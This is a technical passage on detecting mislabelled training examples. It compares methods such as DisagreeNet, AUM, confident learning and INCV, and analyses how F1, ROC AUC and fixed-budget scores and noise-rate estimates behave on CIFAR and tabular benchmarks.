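For a single network, the score in the bottom row is exactly 1 − ELP. This score had already appeared under another name, in the method that Pickler and colleagues call Wrong Event. That method counts the epochs in which the prediction differs from the label and fits a beta mixture to the counts, which makes it very close to DisagreeNet with one network. A related method, Late Stopping, records the first epoch at which the network predicts the label. Its ranking of examples matches that of single-network ELP if the network never forgets a label it has learned, and differs otherwise.

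AUM and single-network ELP therefore differ only in how they measure mismatch. AUM and the full DisagreeNet also differ in the number of networks, and often in how they set the cut-off. If DisagreeNet does better, any of these three differences could be the reason. The scheme has no entry for the number of networks, but adding one would be easy, since any of these scores can be averaged over an ensemble.

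Laying out the options this way also makes it easier to spot missing combinations. Pickler and colleagues counted thirteen that nobody seemed to have tried, and they tested eight.

Some methods don't fit. Confident learning compares each probability with a threshold that depends on the other examples in the class, so editing the rest of the dataset can change whether it flags an example. It also flags examples first and ranks them afterwards. Pickler and colleagues include it anyway, with both out-of-sample and in-sample predictions, to test whether it needs cross-validation. They leave out INCV, reasoning that any other detector could be run in the same repeated rounds.

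## Scoring the flags and the estimated noise rate

Papers on detectors report different scores. Shwartz and colleagues give F1, Chen and colleagues give the share of kept examples that are clean, and Pickler and colleagues give the share of label errors that a detector misses when it may flag only a fixed number of examples. These scores are not directly comparable, and a detector can do very well on one and poorly on another.

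### Precision, recall and F1

With mislabelled examples as the positive class, every example falls into one of four groups:

| | Mislabelled | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | hit | false alarm |
| Not flagged | miss | correctly left alone |

The usual scores follow from the counts:

- precision = hits / (hits + false alarms)
- recall = hits / (hits + misses)
- F1 = 2 / (1/precision + 1/recall) = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

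The last denominator is the number of flagged examples plus the number of mislabelled ones. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A detector with 100% precision and 10% recall has an F1 of 0.18, whereas the ordinary average of the two is 0.55.

Unlike F1, accuracy counts the clean examples that a detector correctly leaves unflagged. Because most examples are clean, this makes almost any detector look better than it is. In one test by Northcutt and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with 20% noise, confident learning's default rule had an accuracy of 89%. Flagging nothing would have given 80%, and a third of the rule's flags were false alarms.

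A false alarm lowers F1 as much as a miss does, even when one does more harm in practice. A false alarm wastes a minute if a team rechecks labels by hand, but it may remove a rare and useful photograph if someone deletes flagged examples automatically. *Annotation Error Detection* (2022), a comparison of methods for finding annotation errors, acknowledges reasons to prioritise either precision or recall and uses F1 as a compromise.

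Recall is hard to measure on real data because it requires knowing how many labels are wrong, including those that no detector flagged. Experts can carefully label a subset to provide an estimate. Most experiments add artificial errors instead, but then any errors already in the dataset are counted as clean. Suppose 5.85% of the CIFAR-100 training labels are already wrong, the rate an earlier audit found in the test labels, and experimenters corrupt another 10% of the training set. A perfect detector would flag about 15.3% of the examples, but its measured F1 would be only 0.79. At an artificial noise rate of 40%, its measured F1 would be 0.96.

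### What flagging everything scores

A detector that flags every example has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the noise rate p. Its F1 is therefore

2p / (1 + p).

Without information about the individual examples, flagging the whole training set gives the highest expected F1. If the noise rate is p and someone flags a random share q of the set, the expected F1 is 2pq/(p + q), which rises with q. At a noise rate of 20%, flagging a random fifth of the examples gives 0.20 and flagging all of them gives 0.33. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove that flagging everything is optimal for any classifier that gives all examples the same score, and consider this behaviour undesirable when positives are rare.

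The noise rate also changes the F1 of a detector that does have information. The table compares flagging everything with an imaginary detector that always flags 90% of the mislabelled examples and 5% of the clean ones:

| Noise rate | F1 for flagging everything | Detector's precision | Detector's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.04 | 27% | 0.41 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 67% | 0.77 |
| 20% | 0.33 | 82% | 0.86 |
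| 40% | 0.57 | 92% | 0.91 |

The detector distinguishes mislabelled examples from clean ones equally well in every row. Its F1 rises only because there are more errors to find and fewer clean examples to flag by mistake. An increase in F1 from 0.77 at 10% noise to 0.91 at 40% therefore doesn't show that a method works better on noisier data.

The score still depends on the noise rate when it is measured as the gain over flagging everything, divided by the largest possible gain. The imaginary detector would get 0.39 at a noise rate of 2% and 0.79 at 40%. It is safest to compare detectors on the same dataset with the same wrong labels.

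The F1 score from flagging every example is still a useful baseline. On CIFAR-100 with asymmetric noise, DisagreeNet with ten networks had an F1 of 0.72 at a noise rate of 10% and 0.62 at 40%. Flagging everything, which requires no training, would score 0.18 and 0.57, so DisagreeNet's advantage falls from 0.54 to 0.05. Its flags can still be useful at the higher noise rate. If a detector with an F1 of 0.62 flags exactly 40% of the examples, 62% of its flags are right, compared with 40% for random flags.

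### The cut that maximises F1

Suppose a detector gives each example a probability of being mislabelled, and these probabilities are right on average. Flagging one more example with probability s adds 2s to the expected numerator of F1 and 1 to the denominator, so F1 rises if 2s is greater than the current F1. Lipton and colleagues show that the best probability threshold is half the highest F1 the detector can reach.

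This cut is never above 50%, and for a weak detector it is much lower. If the best possible F1 is 0.6, the detector should flag every example whose probability of being mislabelled is above 30%, including many that are more likely clean. DisagreeNet cuts where its two fitted curves cross, at a probability of 50%. In the earlier made-up example with 20% noise, that cut gives an F1 of about 0.92, so the best cut would be at roughly 46% and the difference hardly matters. Under asymmetric noise, where the groups overlap more, the crossing point could be noticeably too strict for the best F1, though it would still minimise the number of wrong decisions.

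When the goal is to maximise F1, the best decision about an example also depends on the rest of the dataset. Lipton and colleagues describe an example with a probability of 10%. If that is the highest probability in its batch, flagging the example raises the expected F1. If it sits among many examples at 50%, the best F1 is about 0.67 and the cut is at 33%, so flagging it lowers the expected F1. A team with a fixed cost per check and per remaining error would use the same cut in both cases.

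### Clean or mislabelled as the positive class

Chen and colleagues score INCV with clean examples as the positive class, since they want a clean training set. Their label precision is the share of kept examples that are clean, and their label recall is the share of clean examples that INCV keeps.

Their theory, in which the network's predictions are wrong as often as the labels but independently of them, also gives the scores with mislabelled examples as the positive class. Take 10,000 examples in ten classes with a noise rate of 20%:

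- Of the 8,000 clean examples, the network predicts the right class for 80%. The round keeps these 6,400 and flags the other 1,600.
- For the 2,000 mislabelled examples, the network also makes a mistake 20% of the time, or on 400 of them. Under asymmetric noise, only one mistake is possible for each class, so all 400 predictions match the wrong label and the round keeps those examples.
- Under symmetric noise, a mistake matches the wrong label only one time in nine. The round keeps 44 mislabelled examples and flags 1,956.

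The same result then has these scores:

| | Symmetric noise | Asymmetric noise |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean examples as positive** | | |
| Precision | 99.3% | 94.1% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| F1 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| **Mislabelled examples as positive** | | |
| Precision | 55% | 50% |
| Recall | 98% | 80% |
| F1 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

Under symmetric noise, 99.3% of the kept examples are clean, but only 55% of the flagged examples are mislabelled. The other flags are 1,600 false alarms, which make up a fifth of the clean examples. Under asymmetric noise, the theory predicts a precision of exactly 50% at any noise rate ε, because clean flagged examples and mislabelled flagged examples each make up ε(1 − ε) of all examples.

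The higher F1 scores in the upper half of the table also look less impressive when compared with the score for removing nothing. When 80% of the examples are clean and clean examples count as positive, keeping every example gives an F1 of 0.889. One INCV round scores slightly lower, at 0.886, even though it cuts the noise rate of the training set from 20% to 0.7%. Precision and recall describe this result much better than F1 does.

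INCV itself did better than this theory predicts, but any comparison still has to use the same positive class for every method.

### The quality of a ranking

F1 needs a set of flags, so for a detector that produces scores it depends on both the ranking and the cut. Suppose a detector ranks ten examples from most to least suspicious, and the two mislabelled ones come first and fourth. The F1 depends on how many it flags:

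| Examples flagged | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Two common scores measure the quality of the ranking without needing a cutoff. ROC AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled example ranks above a randomly chosen clean one. The ten examples form sixteen such pairs, and the mislabelled example ranks higher in fourteen of them, so the ROC AUC is 0.875. Average precision is the mean of the precision at each mislabelled example's position. The precision is 1/1 at the first position and 2/4 at the fourth, so the average precision is 0.75.

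A random ranking has an expected ROC AUC of 0.5 at any noise rate. Its average precision is about equal to the noise rate, so average precision has the same problem as F1 when noise rates differ. ROC AUC doesn't have this problem, but a detector can have a high ROC AUC and still raise many false alarms. The imaginary detector that flags 90% of the mislabelled examples and 5% of the clean ones has an ROC AUC of 0.925 at every noise rate, counting ties as half, but at a noise rate of 2%, nearly three quarters of its flags are wrong.

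A detector can rank examples well and still choose a bad cutoff. Under heavy asymmetric noise, AUM still tends to rank wrong labels below right ones, but its threshold samples set the cutoff too low. ROC AUC measures only the ranking, while F1 measures the ranking and cutoff together, so a low F1 doesn't show which one failed. A paper should report both if it claims a better score for ranking examples rather than a better complete detector.

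*Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (2024), a benchmark that involved training about three million models, measures the ranking of examples by ROC AUC and treats the cutoff for flagging them as a setting to tune. The tuning trains a classifier for each candidate cutoff and compares the classifiers' losses on held-out examples. Tuning this way requires no list of known errors, but the held-out examples come from the original training set and may themselves have wrong labels.

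*Annotation Error Detection* also distinguishes detectors that flag examples from detectors that score them. For those that score, it reports average precision, along with precision and recall among the 10% most suspicious examples, assuming someone has time to correct that many. This is realistic for a team that can check only a fixed number of examples, but the cutoff limits the precision or recall a detector can reach. If 5% of the labels are wrong, even a perfect ranking has a precision of only 50% in the top 10%. If 40% are wrong, its recall there can't exceed 25%.

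### Flagging as many examples as there are errors

Pickler and colleagues avoid those limits by matching the budget to the noise rate. If 20% of the labels are wrong, each detector flags the 20% of examples that it ranks as most suspicious. The number of flags then equals the number of mislabelled examples:

hits + false alarms = hits + misses.

False alarms and misses are therefore equal, and so are precision and recall. The harmonic mean of two equal numbers is the same number, so F1 equals them too. Pickler and colleagues report the false negative rate, the share of mislabelled examples that the detector misses. At this budget,

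F1 = precision = recall = 1 − false negative rate.

A false negative rate of 13% thus means an F1 of 0.87. It also means that if someone correctly relabels all the flagged examples in a dataset with 20% noise, 13% of the original errors remain and the noise rate falls to 2.6%.

The baseline changes as well, because no detector can flag everything. Flagging at random gives an F1 equal to the noise rate, 0.20 here, and a false negative rate of 80%. If the budget is a share b of the dataset, random flagging misses a share 1 − b of the errors. A perfect detector misses a share 1 − b/p of them while b is below the noise rate p, and none once b reaches p.

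Some detectors only flag examples, or rank only the examples they have flagged, so they may flag too few to fill the test's budget. If such a detector flags 10% of the examples and the budget is 20%, the test has to choose the other half arbitrarily. To avoid these arbitrary choices, Pickler and colleagues also compared each of four such methods with a continuous score, the margin of the probabilities averaged over all epochs. In each comparison, the score flagged as many examples as the other method had chosen to flag. On CIFAR-100 with 20% asymmetric noise, confident learning's default rule missed 40% of the errors, while the continuous score missed 12% with the same number of flags.

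The fixed budget allows a fair comparison of rankings on one dataset, but not of results at different noise rates. Suppose the scores of clean and mislabelled examples follow two normal curves of equal width, with averages three standard deviations apart. The ROC AUC is then 0.98 at any noise rate, but the false negative rate at the matched budget falls from 17.5% at 10% noise to 12.7% at 20% and 8.1% at 40%. When errors are rare, even a small share of the clean examples can fill enough of the budget to leave many errors unflagged.

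The test also gives every detector the true noise rate, which users rarely have. It therefore doesn't reward methods that can choose a good cutoff themselves or penalize those that have no way to choose one. Even with the detector that ranks examples best, users still have to estimate the noise rate or decide how many labels to check.

### Estimating the noise rate from flags and fitted curves

The simplest estimate of the noise rate is the share of examples that a detector flags. If the detector flags a share r of the mislabelled examples and a share f of the clean ones, the estimate is

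pr + (1 − p)f.

With r = 90% and f = 5%, the estimated noise rate is 6.7% when the true rate is 2%, 22% when it is 20%, and 39% when it is 40%. The estimate is too high when the true rate is below one third and too low when it is above. At one third it is exact, because the numbers of misses and false alarms are equal. Solving for p would correct the estimate, but this requires knowing r and f. Finding them means checking a sample of labels by hand, and a random sample would give the noise rate directly.

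A fitted mixture also gives an estimate of the noise rate, which is the share of examples that belongs to the curve for mislabelled ones. DisagreeNet instead counts the examples below the crossing point, and the two estimates can differ even if the curves fit perfectly. With the curves from the earlier made-up example and a noise rate of 2%, the detector finds about 142 of the 200 errors among 10,000 examples and flags about 21 clean ones. The count therefore gives only 1.6%, while the mixture share would be 2%.

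This doesn't make the mixture share more reliable in practice, because it uses the examples in the overlap, where the shape of the curves matters most, and real scores rarely follow a beta distribution exactly. When the two groups merge into one peak, very different shares may fit almost equally well. Shwartz and colleagues found that DisagreeNet's counts were closer to the true noise rate under symmetric noise than under asymmetric noise, as we would expect if the overlap causes the errors.

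### Confident learning's joint matrix

The joint matrix is confident learning's estimate of how often each given label occurs with each true class. Dividing each cell by the total for its true class gives the noise transition matrix, whose entries are probabilities such as the chance that a real bird gets the label "dog". Dividing by the total for the given label instead gives the reverse probabilities, such as the chance that an example labelled "dog" is really a bird. Someone who wants to fix a labelling process may find these probabilities more useful than a single noise rate, which can also be calculated from the joint matrix.

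Northcutt and colleagues tested the matrix on CIFAR-10 with artificial errors that were more common between some classes than others. The matrix's hundred cells add up to 1, and their root-mean-square error averaged 0.004 at noise rates of 20% and 40%. That is nearly as large as the average cell off the diagonal, which is 0.0044 at a noise rate of 40%.

Small errors in the cells can also add up to a large error in the noise rate. Each row has a fixed total, so any amount missing from the diagonal cell is added to the other cells in that row. With ten rows, a root-mean-square error of 0.004 across the cells allows the estimated noise rate, which is the sum of the off-diagonal cells, to be wrong by as much as 12 percentage points.

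The published detection scores suggest that something close to this happened. One of the confident-learning rules flags as many examples of each label as the matrix suggests, so the share of the dataset it flags is the estimated noise rate. One can recover that share by multiplying the true noise rate by recall and dividing by precision:

| True noise rate | Class pairs without errors | Precision | Recall | Estimated noise rate |
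|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | none | 64% | 96% | 30% |
| 20% | 60% | 65% | 93% | 29% |
| 40% | none | 76% | 94% | 49% |
| 40% | 60% | 74% | 85% | 46% |

The estimate was too high in all four cases, probably because many hard clean photographs passed the threshold of another class.

### Estimating the noise rate from held-out accuracy

INCV estimates the noise rate from the share of held-out examples whose predicted class equals the given label. Chen and colleagues call this share the test accuracy, although it measures agreement with noisy labels. Under their assumptions, an example of true class i gets label j with probability T_ij, and the network independently predicts j with the same probability, so both are j with probability T_ij². The probability that the label and prediction match is the sum of these squares over all classes j.

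Under symmetric noise with c classes, the correct class contributes (1 − ε)². Each of the c − 1 wrong classes contributes (ε/(c − 1))², and together they contribute ε²/(c − 1). The expected accuracy is therefore

A = (1 − ε)² + ε²/(c − 1).

Under asymmetric noise, there is only one wrong class, with probability ε, so

A = (1 − ε)² + ε².

Solving these equations for ε gives the estimates. Taking the lower of the two solutions in each case, they are

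- ε = ((c − 1)/c) × (1 − √(1 − c(1 − A)/(c − 1))) for symmetric noise,
- ε = (1 − √(2A − 1))/2 for asymmetric noise.

The estimated noise rate depends on the formula. With 40% asymmetric noise, the accuracy should be 0.36 + 0.16 = 52%. From that accuracy, the asymmetric formula gives the correct rate of 40%, but the symmetric one gives 28.5% for ten classes. Chen and colleagues used the symmetric formula in all their INCV experiments, including the test with 40% asymmetric noise. A user who doesn't know the type of noise can't tell from the accuracy alone which formula to use.

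An estimate that is too low also makes INCV remove too few high-loss examples. At a noise rate of 40%, it should remove 0.67 for each example it selects, but with an estimate of 28.5% it removes only 0.40. Using the symmetric formula to predict the noise rate of the selected set would be even worse. After one round, the formula would give 1.7%, while the asymmetric theory gives 31%, so the Co-teaching stage would discard far too few examples.

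The formulas also assume that wrong labels are the only reason for a mismatch, and that the network reproduces them fully. Here is what the symmetric formula gives for ten classes when those assumptions fail:

| Case | Accuracy on the noisy labels | Estimated noise rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% symmetric noise, all assumptions hold | 64.4% | 20% |
| 20% noise, network always predicts the true class | 80% | 10.6% |
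| No noise, network misclassifies 10% of the examples | 90% | 5.1% |

The middle case, where the network ignores wrong labels, is the most awkward. Such a network is ideal for detecting wrong labels, and the share of examples it rejects is exactly the noise rate. But the formula cuts that share almost in half because it treats many of the rejections as the network's own mistakes. The small network in INCV fits the wrong labels only partly, so INCV's estimates could easily be too low even under symmetric noise.

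Under heavy asymmetric noise, small errors in the accuracy also cause large changes in the estimated noise rate. If the network's accuracy is 51% instead of 52%, the estimate from the asymmetric formula rises from 40% to 42.9%. If the accuracy is below 50%, the equation has no solution. Noise rates of ε and 1 − ε give the same accuracy, so using the formula requires assuming that most labels are right.

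### Good estimates from bad flags

An accurate estimate of the noise rate is weak evidence that the flags are correct, because false alarms and misses cancel out when the flags are counted. Even flagging 20% of the examples at random gives a perfect estimate if the dataset has 20% noise.

A real detector can flag about the right number of examples even when many of its flags are wrong. Northcutt and colleagues ran a test in which 40% of the labels were wrong and 60% of the class pairs had no errors between them. The strictest confident-learning rule had a precision of 79% and a recall of 78%, so it must have flagged about 39.5% of the examples, close to the true noise rate. About a fifth of its flags were wrong, but it missed about as many errors as it raised false alarms.

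The fixed-budget test, where the number of flags is correct by design, contains a more extreme case. On CIFAR-100 with 20% asymmetric noise, confident learning's simplest rule still missed 63% of the errors when it used held-out predictions. Its F1 was therefore 0.37, not much above the 0.33 for flagging everything, which can't be seen from the number of flags alone.

A bad count is more informative because it limits how good the flags can be. A detector that flags half as many examples as there are errors can't have a recall above 50%, so its F1 can't exceed 0.67. One that flags twice as many can't have a precision above 50%, which gives the same F1 limit. On Clothing1M, DisagreeNet estimates a noise rate of 17% against a presumed 38%, which limits its recall to about 45%. On the animal photographs of Animal-10N, its estimate of 7.8% is close to the presumed 8%, which sets almost no limit,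 so the flags could still be good or bad.

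## Detection results under symmetric and asymmetric noise

Shwartz and colleagues tested DisagreeNet on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (100,000 images in 200 classes), three sets of small photographs to which they added artificial label errors. In the main tests, the ensemble was ten DenseNets, image networks in which each layer receives the output of all the layers before it. They ran every test three times.

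The detection tests compared DisagreeNet with only three other methods: AUM and two mixture models fitted to the loss, one using beta distributions and the other Gaussians. DisagreeNet had a higher F1 than all three, but the paper and Shwartz's thesis both plot the other methods' scores without giving exact values. INCV, MentorNet and the remaining methods appear only in tests of accuracy after retraining.

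It is also hard to tell what produced the lead. DisagreeNet used ten trained networks, while AUM takes about as much computation as training one. The type of network may have differed too. Shwartz and colleagues write that the three competing methods "did not report" an estimated noise rate, which suggests that those methods' scores come from published results rather than new runs with DenseNets. The type of network could matter, because DisagreeNet's F1 on CIFAR-100 with symmetric noise fell when they replaced the DenseNets with ResNet-34, another common type. It fell from 0.90 to 0.84 at a noise rate of 20%, and from 0.92 to 0.89 at 40%.

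### F1 by ensemble size

For DisagreeNet itself there are exact figures. The last column gives the F1 for flagging every example:

| Dataset and noise | 1 network | 2 | 4 | 10 | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10% symmetric | 0.605 | 0.770 | 0.906 | 0.936 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | 0.861 | 0.939 | 0.949 | 0.941 | 0.33 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% symmetric | 0.954 | 0.953 | 0.952 | 0.951 | 0.57 |
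| CIFAR-100, 10% symmetric | 0.225 | 0.855 | 0.854 | 0.864 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% symmetric | 0.890 | 0.895 | 0.897 | 0.899 | 0.33 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% symmetric | 0.890 | 0.917 | 0.924 | 0.927 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% asymmetric | 0.355 | 0.469 | 0.631 | 0.814 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, 20% asymmetric | 0.553 | 0.642 | 0.734 | 0.829 | 0.33 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% asymmetric | 0.739 | 0.795 | 0.826 | 0.812 | 0.57 |
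| CIFAR-100, 10% asymmetric | 0.703 | 0.708 | 0.716 | 0.717 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% asymmetric | 0.727 | 0.732 | 0.735 | 0.737 | 0.33 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% asymmetric | 0.594 | 0.606 | 0.614 | 0.620 | 0.57 |

The benefit of adding networks to the ensemble varies greatly with the noise. On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, one network does as well as ten. With 10% asymmetric noise, going from one network to ten more than doubles F1. F1 was still rising between seven networks (0.748) and ten, so adding more might raise it further.

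On CIFAR-100 with asymmetric noise, the ensemble hardly helps, so the remaining mistakes must come from something its members share. They may all learn the same wrong labels early in training, or the cut-off may be wrong regardless of the ensemble's size.

One low score is almost certainly due to the cut-off. On CIFAR-100 with 10% symmetric noise, one network had an F1 of 0.225, barely better than flagging everything, while two networks had 0.855. A second network can't improve a ranking that much. A single network also scored 0.890 at 20% noise, where there were more wrong labels. If its precision and recall there were both 0.89, it flagged 2.75% of the clean examples. With the same recall and false-positive rate, its F1 at 10% noise would be 0.83. The fitted mixture must have placed the cut-off very badly, perhaps by splitting the clean examples into easy and hard ones.

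The cut-off also seems to cause the small declines in the table, since adding networks should not make the ranking worse. On CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric noise, F1 peaked at 0.950 with three networks and fell to 0.941 with ten.

F1 usually rises with the noise rate because there are more errors to find, but DisagreeNet's F1 was only 0.62 on CIFAR-100 with 40% asymmetric noise. If its precision and recall were both 0.737 at 20% noise, flagging the same shares of mislabelled and clean examples at 40% would have given an F1 of 0.80. Either the ranking or the cut-off is therefore much worse at 40% noise than at 20%.

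### What the F1 scores imply about the noise-rate estimates

DisagreeNet's estimated noise rates also appear only in plots, where the errors are larger under asymmetric noise. The F1 scores limit how large those errors can be. F1 is twice the number of hits divided by the sum of flags and errors, and there can't be more hits than flags or more hits than errors. For an F1 of F and a noise rate of p, the share of examples flagged, which is DisagreeNet's estimate, must therefore lie between

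p × F/(2 − F) and p × (2 − F)/F.

With ten networks, that gives approximately these ranges:

| | Estimate when the true rate is 20% | Estimate when the true rate is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric | 18–23% | 36–44% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric | 16–24% | 35–46% |
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric | 14–28% | 27–59% |
| CIFAR-100, asymmetric | 12–34% | 18–89% |

The F1 scores guarantee fairly good estimates under symmetric noise, but not under asymmetric noise. The estimates could still be good there, since misses and false alarms may cancel out.

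### AUM's precision and recall

Pleiss and colleagues had tested AUM two years earlier on 45,000 training images from each CIFAR dataset and 95,000 from Tiny ImageNet. They compared it with the two loss mixtures and INCV, using a ResNet-32 for every method. For AUM and the mixtures, they trained the networks for 150 epochs without lowering the learning rate.

Under symmetric noise, AUM had the highest precision and recall in most tests, and both were at least 90% when the noise rate was high. All the methods had the most trouble with CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet at low noise rates, where there are many photographs that are correctly labelled but hard to classify, relative to the number of mislabelled ones.

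In this test, Pleiss and colleagues fitted the mixtures to the losses from the last epoch alone, whereas AUM averaged the margin over all 150 epochs. AUM's lead over the mixtures therefore reflects the combined advantages of the margin, the averaging and the threshold samples.

Under asymmetric noise, AUM still had high precision and recall at a noise rate of 20%, but recall dropped at 30% and 40%. Pleiss and colleagues attribute the drop to the threshold samples, whose margins fall below those of the mislabelled examples. This can't be the only cause, because the two mixtures had similarly low recall without using threshold samples.

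### Loss, margin and correctness with the same number of flags

ELP outperformed averaged loss and margin under asymmetric noise, but this result did not show whether ELP ranks the examples better or is just better suited to the beta mixture.

Pickler and colleagues compared scores from a single network. Each score flagged exactly as many examples as there were errors, so their miss rates can be compared directly. They used a nine-layer network, tuned its training by hand on a validation set whose labels were also noisy, and stopped at the epoch with the best validation accuracy. The table gives the percentage of mislabelled examples that each score missed. "Correctness" is ELP with one network.

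| Score | CIFAR-10, 20% sym. | CIFAR-10, 50% sym. | CIFAR-100, 20% sym. | CIFAR-100, 50% sym. | CIFAR-10, 20% asym. | CIFAR-100, 20% asym. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, last epoch | 9.0 | 8.5 | 12.6 | 9.6 | 13.3 | 49.3 |
| Average loss | 7.5 | 6.0 | 9.8 | 8.6 | 15.6 | 47.1 |
| Average margin (AUM) | 7.1 | 5.6 | 9.0 | 8.1 | 8.3 | 22.2 |
| Average correctness | 7.6 | 5.9 | 12.5 | 10.5 | 5.6 | 17.7 |
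| Margin of average probabilities | 7.2 | 5.7 | 9.5 | 8.8 | 6.1 | 17.7 |

Under asymmetric noise, correctness ranks the examples better than margin and far better than loss, so at least part of ELP's advantage does not come from the cut-off. But margin does better on CIFAR-100 with symmetric noise, where it misses 9.0% of the errors and correctness misses 12.5%.

The poor showing of loss on CIFAR-100 has a fairly simple explanation. Loss depends only on the probability of the given label and ignores how the rest is distributed. Take two invented photographs:

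| | Given label | Most likely other class | Loss | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean but hard | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.20 | +1.10 |
| Mislabelled | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.92 | −0.32 |

For the hard but correctly labelled photograph, the network spreads probability over many classes but still gives the most to the given label. For the mislabelled photograph, it has almost learned the wrong label, and most of the remaining probability is on the true class. Loss ranks the correctly labelled photograph as more suspicious, while margin and correctness both rank the mislabelled one as more suspicious. With a hundred classes, probability can spread more widely, and asymmetric noise makes the network especially likely to put a lot of probability on a wrong label.

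Correctness probably performs worse under symmetric noise because it produces ties. If the network never predicts the given label before training stops, the example gets the worst possible score, whether the photograph is hard or the label is wrong. The margin can still separate these examples by how far the given label scored below the top label. Using several networks would break some of the ties, since they rarely all fail on a hard clean photograph at every epoch, but Pickler and colleagues tested only one network at a time.

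The score in the last row of the table is a compromise. It first averages the probabilities over the epochs, then compares the logarithm of the label's average probability with that of the strongest other class. No single epoch can dominate the result, because probabilities are always between 0 and 1, but the score still distinguishes small gaps between the two classes from large ones. It was within one percentage point of the best score in all six tests. Pickler and colleagues recommend it as the default when the type of noise is unknown, which seems right for these datasets.

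Recording only the first epoch in which the network predicts the label, as Late Stopping does, worked much worse than counting all such epochs. On CIFAR-10 with 20% asymmetric noise, it missed 22.0% of the errors, against 5.6% for average correctness. A network may predict a label once by chance and later predict a different one, so a single early match is poor evidence that it has learned the label.

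More elaborate scores gave inconsistent results. CTRL groups the training curves into clusters and takes a vote across several stretches of training to decide which clusters look mislabelled. With correctness as its input, it had the best result on CIFAR-10 with asymmetric noise, missing 5.3%, but it missed 29.5% on CIFAR-100 with the same noise and 40.9% with 20% symmetric noise.

#### Held-out predictions

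Cross-validation made average-margin detection worse in all six tests. The effect was small under symmetric noise, but under asymmetric noise the share of errors missed rose from 8.3% to 18.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 22.2% to 35.5% on CIFAR-100.

This casts some doubt on the reasoning behind the voting filters and INCV. Pickler and colleagues suggest two causes but did not test them: each network has less data to learn from, and the scores of networks trained on different folds may not be comparable. A third possible cause is that, under asymmetric noise, a network can learn the same mistake from other mislabelled examples, so cross-validation reduces each network's training data without removing the main problem.

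#### Choosing which epochs to average

Pickler and colleagues also tried tuning the scores with a few examples whose labels they knew to be right or wrong. They trained for twice as long and searched for the best range of epochs to average. They conclude that tuning makes little difference, which is true for the margin of average probabilities. On CIFAR-10 with asymmetric noise, its misses fell only from 6.1% to 5.2% when 5% of the training set was used for tuning. For average loss, however, they fell from 15.9% to 7.5%. Loss can evidently work quite well on this dataset if the epochs are chosen well, but on CIFAR-100 it still missed 40.9% after the same tuning.

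#### Tables of numbers

The benchmark includes seven datasets that consist of numerical or categorical measurements, all with 20% symmetric noise. Here the choice between margin and correctness mattered less than the choice of dataset:

| Dataset | Classes | Missed by average margin | Missed by average correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 2 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Electric motor faults | 11 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
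| Letters | 26 | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| Human activity | 6 | 7.7% | 6.3% |
| Satellite images | 6 | 10.7% | 15.3% |
| Credit fraud | 2 | 11.5% | 11.8% |
| Fetal heart traces | 3 | 31.1% | 29.5% |

With two classes, symmetric and asymmetric noise are the same, because each example has only one possible wrong label. Both scores still found nearly every error in the mushroom data. Concentrating the errors in one wrong class does little harm if the measurements separate the classes cleanly, but much more if the network would have trouble telling the classes apart anyway.

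Cross-validation helped in a few cases on these datasets. On the human activity dataset, where the network had memorised many wrong labels by the end of training, the last epoch's margin missed 31.8% of the errors with ordinary training and 25.7% with held-out predictions. Averaging the margin over the epochs of ordinary training still missed far fewer, at 7.7%.

### Is DisagreeNet's problem the cut-off or the ranking?

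The benchmark's results convert directly to F1, which is one minus the share of errors missed. At a noise rate of 20%, DisagreeNet compares with the same score from one network as follows:

| | One network, true noise rate given | DisagreeNet, one network | DisagreeNet, ten networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
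| CIFAR-100, asymmetric | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

The methods perform similarly under symmetric noise, but under asymmetric noise the benchmark's single network beats DisagreeNet's ten DenseNets, even though both use the same kind of record. The cut-off is the most likely cause, since the benchmark supplies the true noise rate and DisagreeNet has to set its cut-off without it.

A badly placed cutoff could lower the score this much. If 20% of the CIFAR-10 examples were mislabelled, one DenseNet that ranked them perfectly would still score only 0.55 if it flagged 52% of them, or just 8%. The collapse on CIFAR-100 with 10% symmetric noise shows that the mixture sometimes places the cutoff that badly.

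The other possible cause is the network, but the DenseNets can't have been worse at this task in general, because a single one outscored the nine-layer network on CIFAR-100 with symmetric noise, even though it wasn't given the noise rate. Pleiss and colleagues also found that AUM rankings from different networks had a rank correlation of 98%. This suggests that the choice of network matters little, although a correlation over the whole training set can be high even when the rankings differ among the few examples near the cutoff.

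Training length also differs, and it affects the cutoff more than the ranking. Once a network has fitted every label, each further epoch adds one match to every example, so the order stays the same. But the scores bunch up near 1, which changes the shapes that the beta curves must fit.

These results suggest that the cut-off is the larger part of the problem at 20% asymmetric noise, at least on CIFAR-10. They don't prove it, because the two groups trained their networks differently and may have paired the classes differently when they created the errors, which matters if some pairs are easier to confuse. The benchmark has no result for comparison at 40% asymmetric noise, so the F1 of 0.62 on CIFAR-100 could still come from a poor ranking.

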